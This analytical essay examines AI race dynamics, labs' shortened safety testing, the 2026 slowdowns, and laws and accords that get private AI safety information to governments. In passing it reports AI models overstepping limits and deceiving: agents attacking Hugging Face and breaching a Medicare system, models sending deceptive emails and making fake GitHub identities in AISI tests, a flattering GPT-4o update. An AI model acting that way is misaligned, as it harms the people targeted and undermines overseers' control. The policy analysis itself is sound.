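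This argument depends on the assumption that AI will give the leading country a decisive military advantage. If AI instead spreads gradually through both economies, a country that is slightly behind can catch up, and both sides have less reason to race or attack.

### Races in which both sides can slow down

In the models so far, each side decides once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

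Whether firms race depends on how large that risk is. If it is low, they can't sustain a joint slowdown. If it is high enough, each firm has reason to slow down even if the other keeps racing. In between, either racing or pacing (keeping capabilities level with safety) can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

In one of the paper's examples, two firms that start level each get 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But if the other firm will race regardless, a firm with a small lead gets 0.340 by pacing until the other catches up and 0.345 by racing throughout. So it races, even though both firms would do better if both paced. The states in the first example can get stuck racing in the same way.

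Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide a new model for a while before deploying it, which makes it more tempting to race secretly while pretending to pace. With the same numbers and a constant risk of disaster, secret racing is worth 0.345 if the rival finds out immediately and almost 0.417 if it never does. Pacing is worth 0.400, so the agreement holds only if the rival finds out in less than about 0.61 of the model's time units. Those units are arbitrary, so this limit can't be converted into a safe number of months in practice.

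In this range of risk, firms find restraint easier when they learn promptly what their rivals are doing. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but their teams choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn. A firm therefore gains less from cheating if it knows its rival will soon notice. Firms may still keep racing however quickly they learn about each other, so openness makes slowing down possible without guaranteeing it.

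### What happens when people play these games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which participants run governments and AI companies. The sessions took place between 2020 and 2024 and totalled almost 200 hours.

Races usually developed between the companies, which emphasized safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments kept reacting to the previous generation of AI because they didn't know what the companies were working on. Even after players had agreed to slow down, they often deceived and struggled to trust each other. Losing sides often used military force to stop the winners from deploying their AI.

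The evidence comes from what three facilitators remembered of a game designed partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The game puts players in conditions that resemble a race, so it can't show how often real governments would start one. It is better evidence of how people behave once they believe they are in a race. Katzke and Futerman cite these games to support their claim that the losing side might attack, so the two papers are not independent on that point.

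*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which pairs of participants competed under the same rules while the researchers varied how much a player could lose by taking risks. Players made unsafe choices when they fell behind. This suggests that convincing a government it is losing could make it less careful, though a government has advisers and rules, and has much more at stake than a participant in an experiment.

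### Why the truth may not slow a race

A correction can come too late to stop the race. In the first example, officials who learn that the report was false still see a rival that is now racing. If they stop alone, their payoff is 0. To stop safely, they need to be at least two-thirds confident that the rival will stop too, and learning that the rival was harmless a year ago does not make them that confident.

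Something like this happened with the first atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. But they also cite Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear Germany would lose the war. By then the project had other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan.

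Accurate information can also be alarming. Before October 1957, American officials underestimated the Soviet satellite programme, and President Eisenhower did not treat speed as a priority for the American one. After the launch of Sputnik that month revealed their mistake, Eisenhower gave the delayed Vanguard satellite project higher priority, and the United States launched its first satellite within four months.

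If American officials learn that China is far behind, they may feel able to slow down. But by Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, China is more likely to risk sabotaging or attacking the American project if it knows it can't win than if it thinks it has a good chance.

The estimates of how far China trails are ambiguous in the same way. Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead is much the same rule that the leader follows in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Under that rule, officials who had believed DeepSeek's implied gap of two months and then accepted CAISI's estimate of eight would have more time for safety, while officials who had believed eight months and then learned the truth was two would have less.

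## How competition between firms and between states feed each other

Most models of racing treat each country as a single player. In practice companies build the AI, and they also compete with each other at home, so a race between countries can speed up because American firms are fighting over customers. The two kinds of competition may form a loop:

- one company's release pushes its rivals to test their own models less
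- the rivals then know less about those models when they release them
- governments abroad treat the companies' progress as national progress
- each government answers with contracts and lenient rules, which make speed more profitable

There is fairly good evidence that competition has shortened testing, and that Chinese military researchers have interpreted a foreign company's progress as part of its home state's power. The evidence is weaker on how much short tests miss and on whether government support makes companies hurry.

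### Less time for testing

In early 2023 Google was rushing to release Bard, its answer to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported that staff who assessed the risks thought Bard was not ready, and that Jen Gennai, who oversaw their work, overruled them. Gennai said she had passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch.

At OpenAI, the reported time for safety testing fell from months to days.

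| Model | Release | Reported testing time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months | Financial Times |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week | Washington Post |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | Financial Times |

OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to get ahead of Google. The Financial Times' sources also blamed competition for the hurried tests of o3. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and said automation had since made its testing more efficient.

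These figures cover different tests and different testers, so they can't show exactly how much testing shrank. A model that improves only a little on its predecessor may also need less testing than GPT-4 did. Most of the accounts come from unnamed people, some of whom might have wanted more time regardless of what Google was doing. Still, the reports agree that testing shrank, and the main explanation they give is competition.

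### What a short test can miss

One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A one-week test using the same methods would have missed them. The Wall Street Journal reported that an analysis after GPT-4o's launch found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's system card, published three months after the launch, rated this risk "medium", a level at which its rules allowed release, so rushing the tests may have done little harm in that case.

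Extra time doesn't help if nobody is looking for the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had no specific test for flattery before the release, and it went ahead even though some expert testers felt the model was slightly off.

Short tests also limit what governments can learn, because a disclosure law can only make a company hand over the results it had time to get.

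### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some companies have written competition into their safety policies. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

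The argument for such a clause is that a company protects nobody by holding back a product if a more dangerous one is already on sale. But if three companies each promise only to stay a little safer than the least careful developer, one reckless release lowers the minimum for all three. OpenAI's other conditions should limit this, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, so the clause may change.

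In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor and Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy is therefore least likely to require a pause when the race is close, which is when companies have most reason to take risks.

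### Spending that makes delay expensive

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a combined total of about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, lists Anthropic's recent computing deals, including $45 billion with Nscale, $35 billion with Lambda, and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years.

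Commitments on this scale make delays expensive. Anthropic's prospectus listed $69.8 billion due within 12 months, or about $190 million a day, so about $8 billion would fall due during a six-week delay. Anthropic would not lose all of that, since it could use the same chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments. But a company that must pay for its chips however it uses them has a strong reason to keep releasing products that bring in money.

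It is harder to say how much of this spending is a response to rivals. Customers want more computing power than the companies can supply, so some of the investment would probably go ahead without a race.

### How governments read companies' progress

In 2016 AlphaGo, a system made by DeepMind in London, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao studied the reaction in more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. Xiao used the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining other data series that had followed a similar path before it. Xiao found that AlphaGo was a "Sputnik moment" that significantly increased the Chinese army's publications on AI.

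*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes Xiao's observation that Chinese military researchers saw private firms' capabilities "as an extension of state capabilities". Chinese researchers connected AlphaGo with the US government without that government having to do anything, even though AlphaGo was a game-playing program built by DeepMind, a British laboratory owned by Google's American parent company.

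This is the best evidence for any part of the loop, although it concerns a single event ten years ago. A military can publish more about AI without spending much more on it. China also began a large reorganization of its armed forces in late 2015, which might have changed what its researchers wrote about.

Xiao's dissertation also argues that states tend to impose sanctions just before they lose their leverage, and cites the American chip controls as an example. On this theory, progress by Chinese firms can provoke the American government into imposing sanctions. The example is questionable, since China was supposedly nearing technological independence at the time but is still far behind in chips.

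Americans who see Chinese companies as part of the state have some reason to. CSET describes a Chinese policy of drawing civilian firms into military modernization. Private companies have won most of the contracts to build tools for the Chinese army using DeepSeek's models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. But anyone can download those models, so the contracts don't show that DeepSeek built them for the army.

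Patell and Guest worry that a rival who expects American AI to threaten its survival might attack first. They propose that the United States try to reassure other countries that it would not use AI in this way, and use a simple model to show why that is hard. Suppose a preventive war would do the rival harm c, and domination by an aggressive United States would do it harm V. The rival holds back only if it thinks the chance that the United States will turn aggressive is no higher than c/V. If domination would be ten times as bad as the war, that limit is 10%. A promise from the current president may not bring the rival's estimate that low, because the next president could break it. If the rival also regards American companies as part of the state, their boasts could undo some of the reassurance.

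### What the Pentagon rewards

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These sums are small for the companies. The full $200 million would equal about 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The Pentagon's later purchasing rules put more emphasis on speed. In a January 2026 strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove.

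A developer that follows the executive order of June 2026 gives the government a new model 30 days before release. If the military then starts using it within 30 days of release, officials have about two months to find whatever the company's tests missed.

Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, promised that the department would "match the velocity of America's AI industry", according to ExecutiveGov. If he meant this literally, competition between OpenAI and Google for customers would also set the pace of American military AI. Chinese officials would see the military result, even though the cause was commercial.

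Lenient rules are probably worth more to the companies than these contracts. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes a technology lobbyist who argued that separate state laws would slow America down in its race with China. It also quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

The claim that companies hurry because of all this is an inference. A developer that already wants to beat its rivals to market might release its models on the same dates even if it had no military customers. Hegseth's 30 days also start at public release, so a company can take longer before release without failing the test. In the meantime, though, it would have an older model to offer than a rival that had released sooner.

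### How smaller wars feed the rivalry

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that wars between or within smaller countries are likely to speed up military AI competition between great powers, because they show which capabilities work and help them spread. In 2024 there were 61 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. The paper also reports that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are already exchanging military knowledge.

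Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, which gives some idea of how quickly a technique can spread. People linked to the cartels later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train with drones, but the attacks had multiplied before those reports. The example is weak evidence about AI, both because of this timing and because human skill is what has spread so far.

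Kempkey and colleagues judge only the direction of the effect and do not estimate how much faster the great powers would arm. They also do not measure the risk from direct great-power rivalry for comparison. A war could even calm a rivalry by exposing a weapon that doesn't work, because a supplier can't control a battlefield as it can a sales demonstration. But governments and suppliers may not disclose such failures.

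### The slowdowns of 2026

If competition always won, no company would slow down unless its rivals did. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic did so several times.

| When | Company | What it held back | Circumstances | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | The model's hacking ability | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Two weeks |
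| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | It had disclosed three breaches in July | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its frontier models | A model had gained limited internet access | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | It did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests | No new date given |
| November–January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, by its own account | At least six weeks |

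Four of the six followed an incident or a bad test result, and the other two were Anthropic's. A company that has just lost control of its agents has reasons to stop, such as lawsuits and angry governments, that have little to do with its rivals.

OpenAI's September pause also shows how little outsiders can see. The company restarted training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for three weeks anyone relying on public statements would have thought it was still paused. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which suggests that even a short pause can make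 models safer to train.

In July, 1,171 people at frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Their signatures are good evidence that people inside the companies feel this pressure. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one.

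On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive made a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom" and that companies must improve their models more slowly. Within nine hours the four biggest American developers had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

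The companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later, and two more models in November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company could release models it has already trained while slowing the training of the next, so these releases don't prove bad faith. But outsiders could see only the releases, and had to take the companies' word on whether training had slowed.

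### How much is a six-week delay worth?

On 30 November, Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*) announced the six-week delay in pretraining, the long first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous body of data. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). On those figures, Anthropic gave up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China.

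The real delay was probably shorter, because Anthropic continued smaller research projects that would make up some of the time. But it also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to working on safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors. After the company went public, Amodei presented the delay as an example for the industry.

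Competition can also make companies more cautious. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top", but concedes that it works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that this is a good trade, because he thinks Anthropic encourages its rivals to race to superintelligence in return for safety standards that are far too low.

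A few hours after the second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed their own limits on how far AI should surpass people. This is consistent with Amodei's claim that rivals copy each other's caution, though OpenAI gives up much less by proposing limits than it would by delaying.

### Would China slow down too?

President Trump rejected a slowdown by pointing to China, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Here, rivalry between states worked against restraint by companies, much as we would expect from the loop.

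His objection assumes that Chinese developers would keep their speed if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies so closely. Chinese developers learn from American models' outputs (distillation), published techniques and methods already shown to work. If this saves them about seven months, American companies also speed up China when they rush, and holding back a new model leaves Chinese developers with less to copy. The estimate depends partly on how much distillation helps, which outsiders can't measure well.

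In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks even a secure American lead would be far too short, because he expects making superintelligence safe to take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If negotiations failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

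Amodei also supports talks with China, but with strict chip controls. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that he wants the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead. Asked about his argument that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, China's Foreign Ministry condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times saw even the call for a slowdown in terms of the rivalry, as an attempt to lock in America's advantage.

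### Who gains if everyone slows down

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, told supporters of the September proposal to "stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic". In 2025 he had already accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wanted rules to protect it from competitors. Sacks has an interest too, as a technology investor.

Global Times made much the same charge and quoted Sacks. It noted that Amodei's essay appeared the day after the press reported Anthropic's listing plans. The newspaper also has its own reasons to attack him, since it belongs to the Chinese state and Chinese developers would benefit if the chip controls he supports ended.

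One analyst told Global Times that talk of safety could disguise a slowdown in Anthropic's revenue. The company's later figures don't support this, because its third-quarter revenue exceeded its revenue for the whole first half of the year. The newspaper makes a stronger point when it contrasts the call for a slower pace with Anthropic's enormous computing deals. Anthropic could use that capacity to serve customers, but also to train larger models.

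The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A leading company gains from a rule that keeps every company in its current position, but loses if it slows down alone. Anthropic's six-week delay is therefore better evidence of real concern than its support for legislation, though it was a small sacrifice for a company that had just raised $81.3 billion.

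Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the second essay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The rise isn't clear evidence of how investors saw the essay, because the company joined the MSCI indexes the same day, which forced some funds to buy the shares, and a broker recommended them.

Other companies' financial interests in a slowdown differ. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down could benefit developers financially, since each new model costs much more than the last. Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed a slowdown, and fewer new models would mean fewer orders for the company's chips.

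The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the capture theory. He argues that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, and that business loses power over an issue as voters start to care about it. The debate over AI is public, but some of the legislation is drafted in private. In October a bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, particularly on whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei now says that states should be free to set stricter rules.

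Amodei wants the law to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to set the threshold. A high threshold would spare start-ups, which weakens the charge that he wants to shut them out, but a low one could burden small companies and developers of open-weight models much more than it would burden Anthropic.

His most specific proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic says Claude already leads a quarter of its AI research. If that figure is right, the rule would set Anthropic back considerably, but it would also stop a rival from using the same method to overtake Anthropic.

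Anthropic and OpenAI also have an innocent reason to ask for a law, because competitors that agreed among themselves to slow down might break antitrust law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that a government-backed slowdown would create a cartel anyway. Asking for a law therefore doesn't show whether a company sincerely wants everyone to slow down or wants a legal cartel, since it would need the government's help for either.

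## What gets private information to governments

Lee and Hedlin pointed out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (October 2026) that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills that would change this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, had stalled in Congress. Federal officials therefore rely on state laws, voluntary testing, securities rules and employees willing to talk, any one of which a determined developer could get round.

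### Laws against silence

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. This reporting requirement is one of the most useful parts of the law because it covers models the public has never seen.

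Developers also have to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to escape its controls counts only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report it. Even if OpenAI had been required to report it, the report would have gone to California, not Australia.

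The maximum fine under California's law is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows that law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, which has long experience examining reluctant companies.

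The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the EU AI Act, it can demand documents from any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. If the documents aren't enough, it can test the model and ask for the source code. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent requests for information that month. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for a false or incomplete answer. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion.

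Officials with such powers could start by asking for a list of every test a developer has run. As Dye's work implies, a company can hide a bad result much more easily while others doubt that it exists. But the Commission has to keep companies' secrets, so American officials may learn very little from its questions. The Act also does little about models that a developer never puts on the market.

Companies can comply with a disclosure law by publishing a vague or flattering account of themselves. Illinois's audit law, SB 315, targets this weakness. An auditor can compare a company's safety policy with its internal records, which an ordinary reader can't do. However, an audit is only as good as the standard the auditor applies, and a company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one.

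The state laws may not last. In January, the Justice Department announced a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that a new AI task force, which the department announced in November, is taking over that work.

### Testers who choose their own tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American CAISI can run tests the developer did not design, but neither has a legal right to see an unreleased model, so they rely on companies to give them access voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American body in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

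AISI sometimes gets access that no customer has. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and without some of their main safety filters. The models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

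AISI published this even though it embarrassed the companies, whose cooperation it needs, and the institute itself, which had failed to contain the models. Its earlier results had largely supported Anthropic's warning about Mythos, so it has published findings both favorable and unfavorable to developers. That record is a good reason to trust it, though outsiders can't see what it has chosen not to publish.

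Lee and Hedlin put CAISI's annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for AISI, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments for the next 12 months average about $15 million every two hours. Lee and Hedlin also doubt that any federal body has enough computing power to run its own tests of the largest models.

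A developer can evade government testing by submitting a weaker version of its model or by changing the model after the tests. Testers can also miss things, such as the Fable 5 jailbreak that Amazon reported.

### Executive Order 14409

The federal testing scheme that President Trump signed in June 2026 replaced the draft he had postponed in May. The full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works like this:

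1. Agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners".
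4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early.

The order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which could be well before the public does. Press reports usually describe it as 30 days before public release, so the government might see a model earlier than they suggest, but only if the developer offers it. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

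The classified test covers only hacking, so a model that could help build a biological weapon or automate AI research might not qualify. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the order was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for "incremental version numbers", according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Developers choose their own version numbers and could present a new model as a minor update, so officials need some other way to spot a step change.

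Agencies finished the detailed framework by the start of August, but the White House did not publish it. Nolan's sources say it covers only closed models. That apparently excludes the open-weight Chinese models that worry Washington most, although officials can download and test those anyway. Officials also reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible.

Under the framework, developers may have to limit their own employees' access to a model while the government reviews it, according to an Axios report that Nolan cites. If so, the framework is one of the few American measures that affect internal deployment. The restriction would also give developers a reason not to volunteer a model for review, or to wait until they have finished using it for research.

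It is hard to tell what the scheme has produced. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive". But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results, or even say whether a company took part. A legislator who wanted to know whether the order was working would therefore have to ask the people running it.

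### Outsiders inside the companies

Tests at release don't show what happened during training. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could read training logs, sit in on meetings and ask why the company had abandoned a study. An evaluator at OpenAI might have learned about the Medicare breach weeks before the Australians did.

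An evaluator's contract determines what it can tell the government. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and a company could demand the same right over an embedded evaluator's reports. It could also keep the evaluator out of important meetings. Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may start to see things as the staff do, or hope for a job there. The promises would be worth much more if evaluators could report directly to a government body without the company's permission.

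On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Its main promises, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), are that each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and send the reports to a committee of its board.

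The findings therefore go to the company's own directors. Lee and Hedlin note that the accord sets no requirement or deadline for companies to notify regulators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An audit could still help officials indirectly, since directors who have read a bad report will find it harder to claim ignorance later.

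The companies have since agreed to some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees meet by then. As of early December, the accord had produced no audits that outsiders could read.

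The design resembles a financial audit, but it lacks the common standards that accountants apply. Since the Enron scandal, American auditors of listed companies have also had their own regulator. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other work than for the audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, though the companies promise to meet and develop standards. Six companies could each pass with a different auditor, and an official would have no way to compare them.

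The accord could gain some legal force over time. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court might then hold a developer to promises that nobody can enforce today.

The administration has also created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force will consult AI companies, public interest groups and religious organizations, among others. Lee and Hedlin report that it is working out how companies should tell the government about hacks and other AI incidents. The force is not a regulator, so someone else would have to make its recommendations binding.

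### Staff who know more than the auditors

Employees often know what a company left out of its reports, but speaking up can end their careers. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain staff for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The protection covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who notices a problem while training a model may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

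A lot of worrying conduct is legal. A company may break no law when it exaggerates a Chinese model's ability in a private briefing or shelves an unwelcome study. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect people who report serious dangers even if no law was broken. OpenAI called for whistleblower protections in June 2026, two years after Vox exposed OpenAI's agreements with departing staff.

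European whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but they probably do little for an engineer in San Francisco. The US Securities and Exchange Commission protects informants and can pay them between 10% and 30% of what the government collects if their tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million. It does so only for violations of securities law, so an employee has to show that the company misled investors, not just officials.

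Companies can defeat whistleblower laws by limiting how many people know something. If only five employees have seen a result, the company can easily guess who reported it. Officials also need someone who can assess tips, because a frightened employee may be wrong about the danger.

### Penalties for misleading investors

Companies' statements are more credible when securities law penalizes false ones. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a seriously false prospectus without having to prove intent to deceive. This is probably why some of the most informative facts about Anthropic, including its computing commitments and a delay in training, first appeared in its prospectus. As a listed company, it must now also publish regular accounts.

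The law has large gaps, though. In a 2024 case about Macquarie Infrastructure, the Supreme Court ruled that a company's silence breaks the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. The information also has to matter to investors, who may not care about a dangerous capability that has no effect on profits. Listed companies must report serious cyberattacks within four business days of deciding that the attacks matter to investors. But that rule covers attacks on a company's own systems, so it would not normally apply if the company's AI agents broke into somebody else's computers.

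OpenAI is private, so it doesn't have to publish regular reports for investors, although laws against defrauding them still apply. Much of what companies tell officials never reaches investors. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a separate crime, but a vague claim such as Altman's "I've heard things" is almost impossible to prove false.

Enforcement depends on a government that has other priorities. According to The National Law Review, the Justice Department's new task force will coordinate cases against companies that use AI for fraud, but it must also help protect American leadership in AI. Prosecutors who think a developer is essential to that leadership might hesitate to charge it.

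### A line between Washington and Beijing

All the measures so far give a government information about its own companies, or about companies that sell in its market. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported in November that it was still unclear what would count as an incident and who would answer on each side.

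Such a channel is a confidence-building measure, a tool that reduces misunderstandings between states without limiting their weapons. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) proposed several for AI, including hotlines, incident sharing and joint tests. Developers helped design these measures too. OpenAI co-hosted the workshop behind the proposals, and people from Anthropic and Microsoft contributed.

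Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital. Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. Washington could call to explain that it was an accident, but only if it knew about the break-in. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and a crisis with China might develop in hours. Lee and Hedlin likewise point out that AI companies in both countries do not yet supply the information that a channel between the two governments would need. China has broad power over its companies, but it divides oversight of AI among several agencies and has no central body for testing models.

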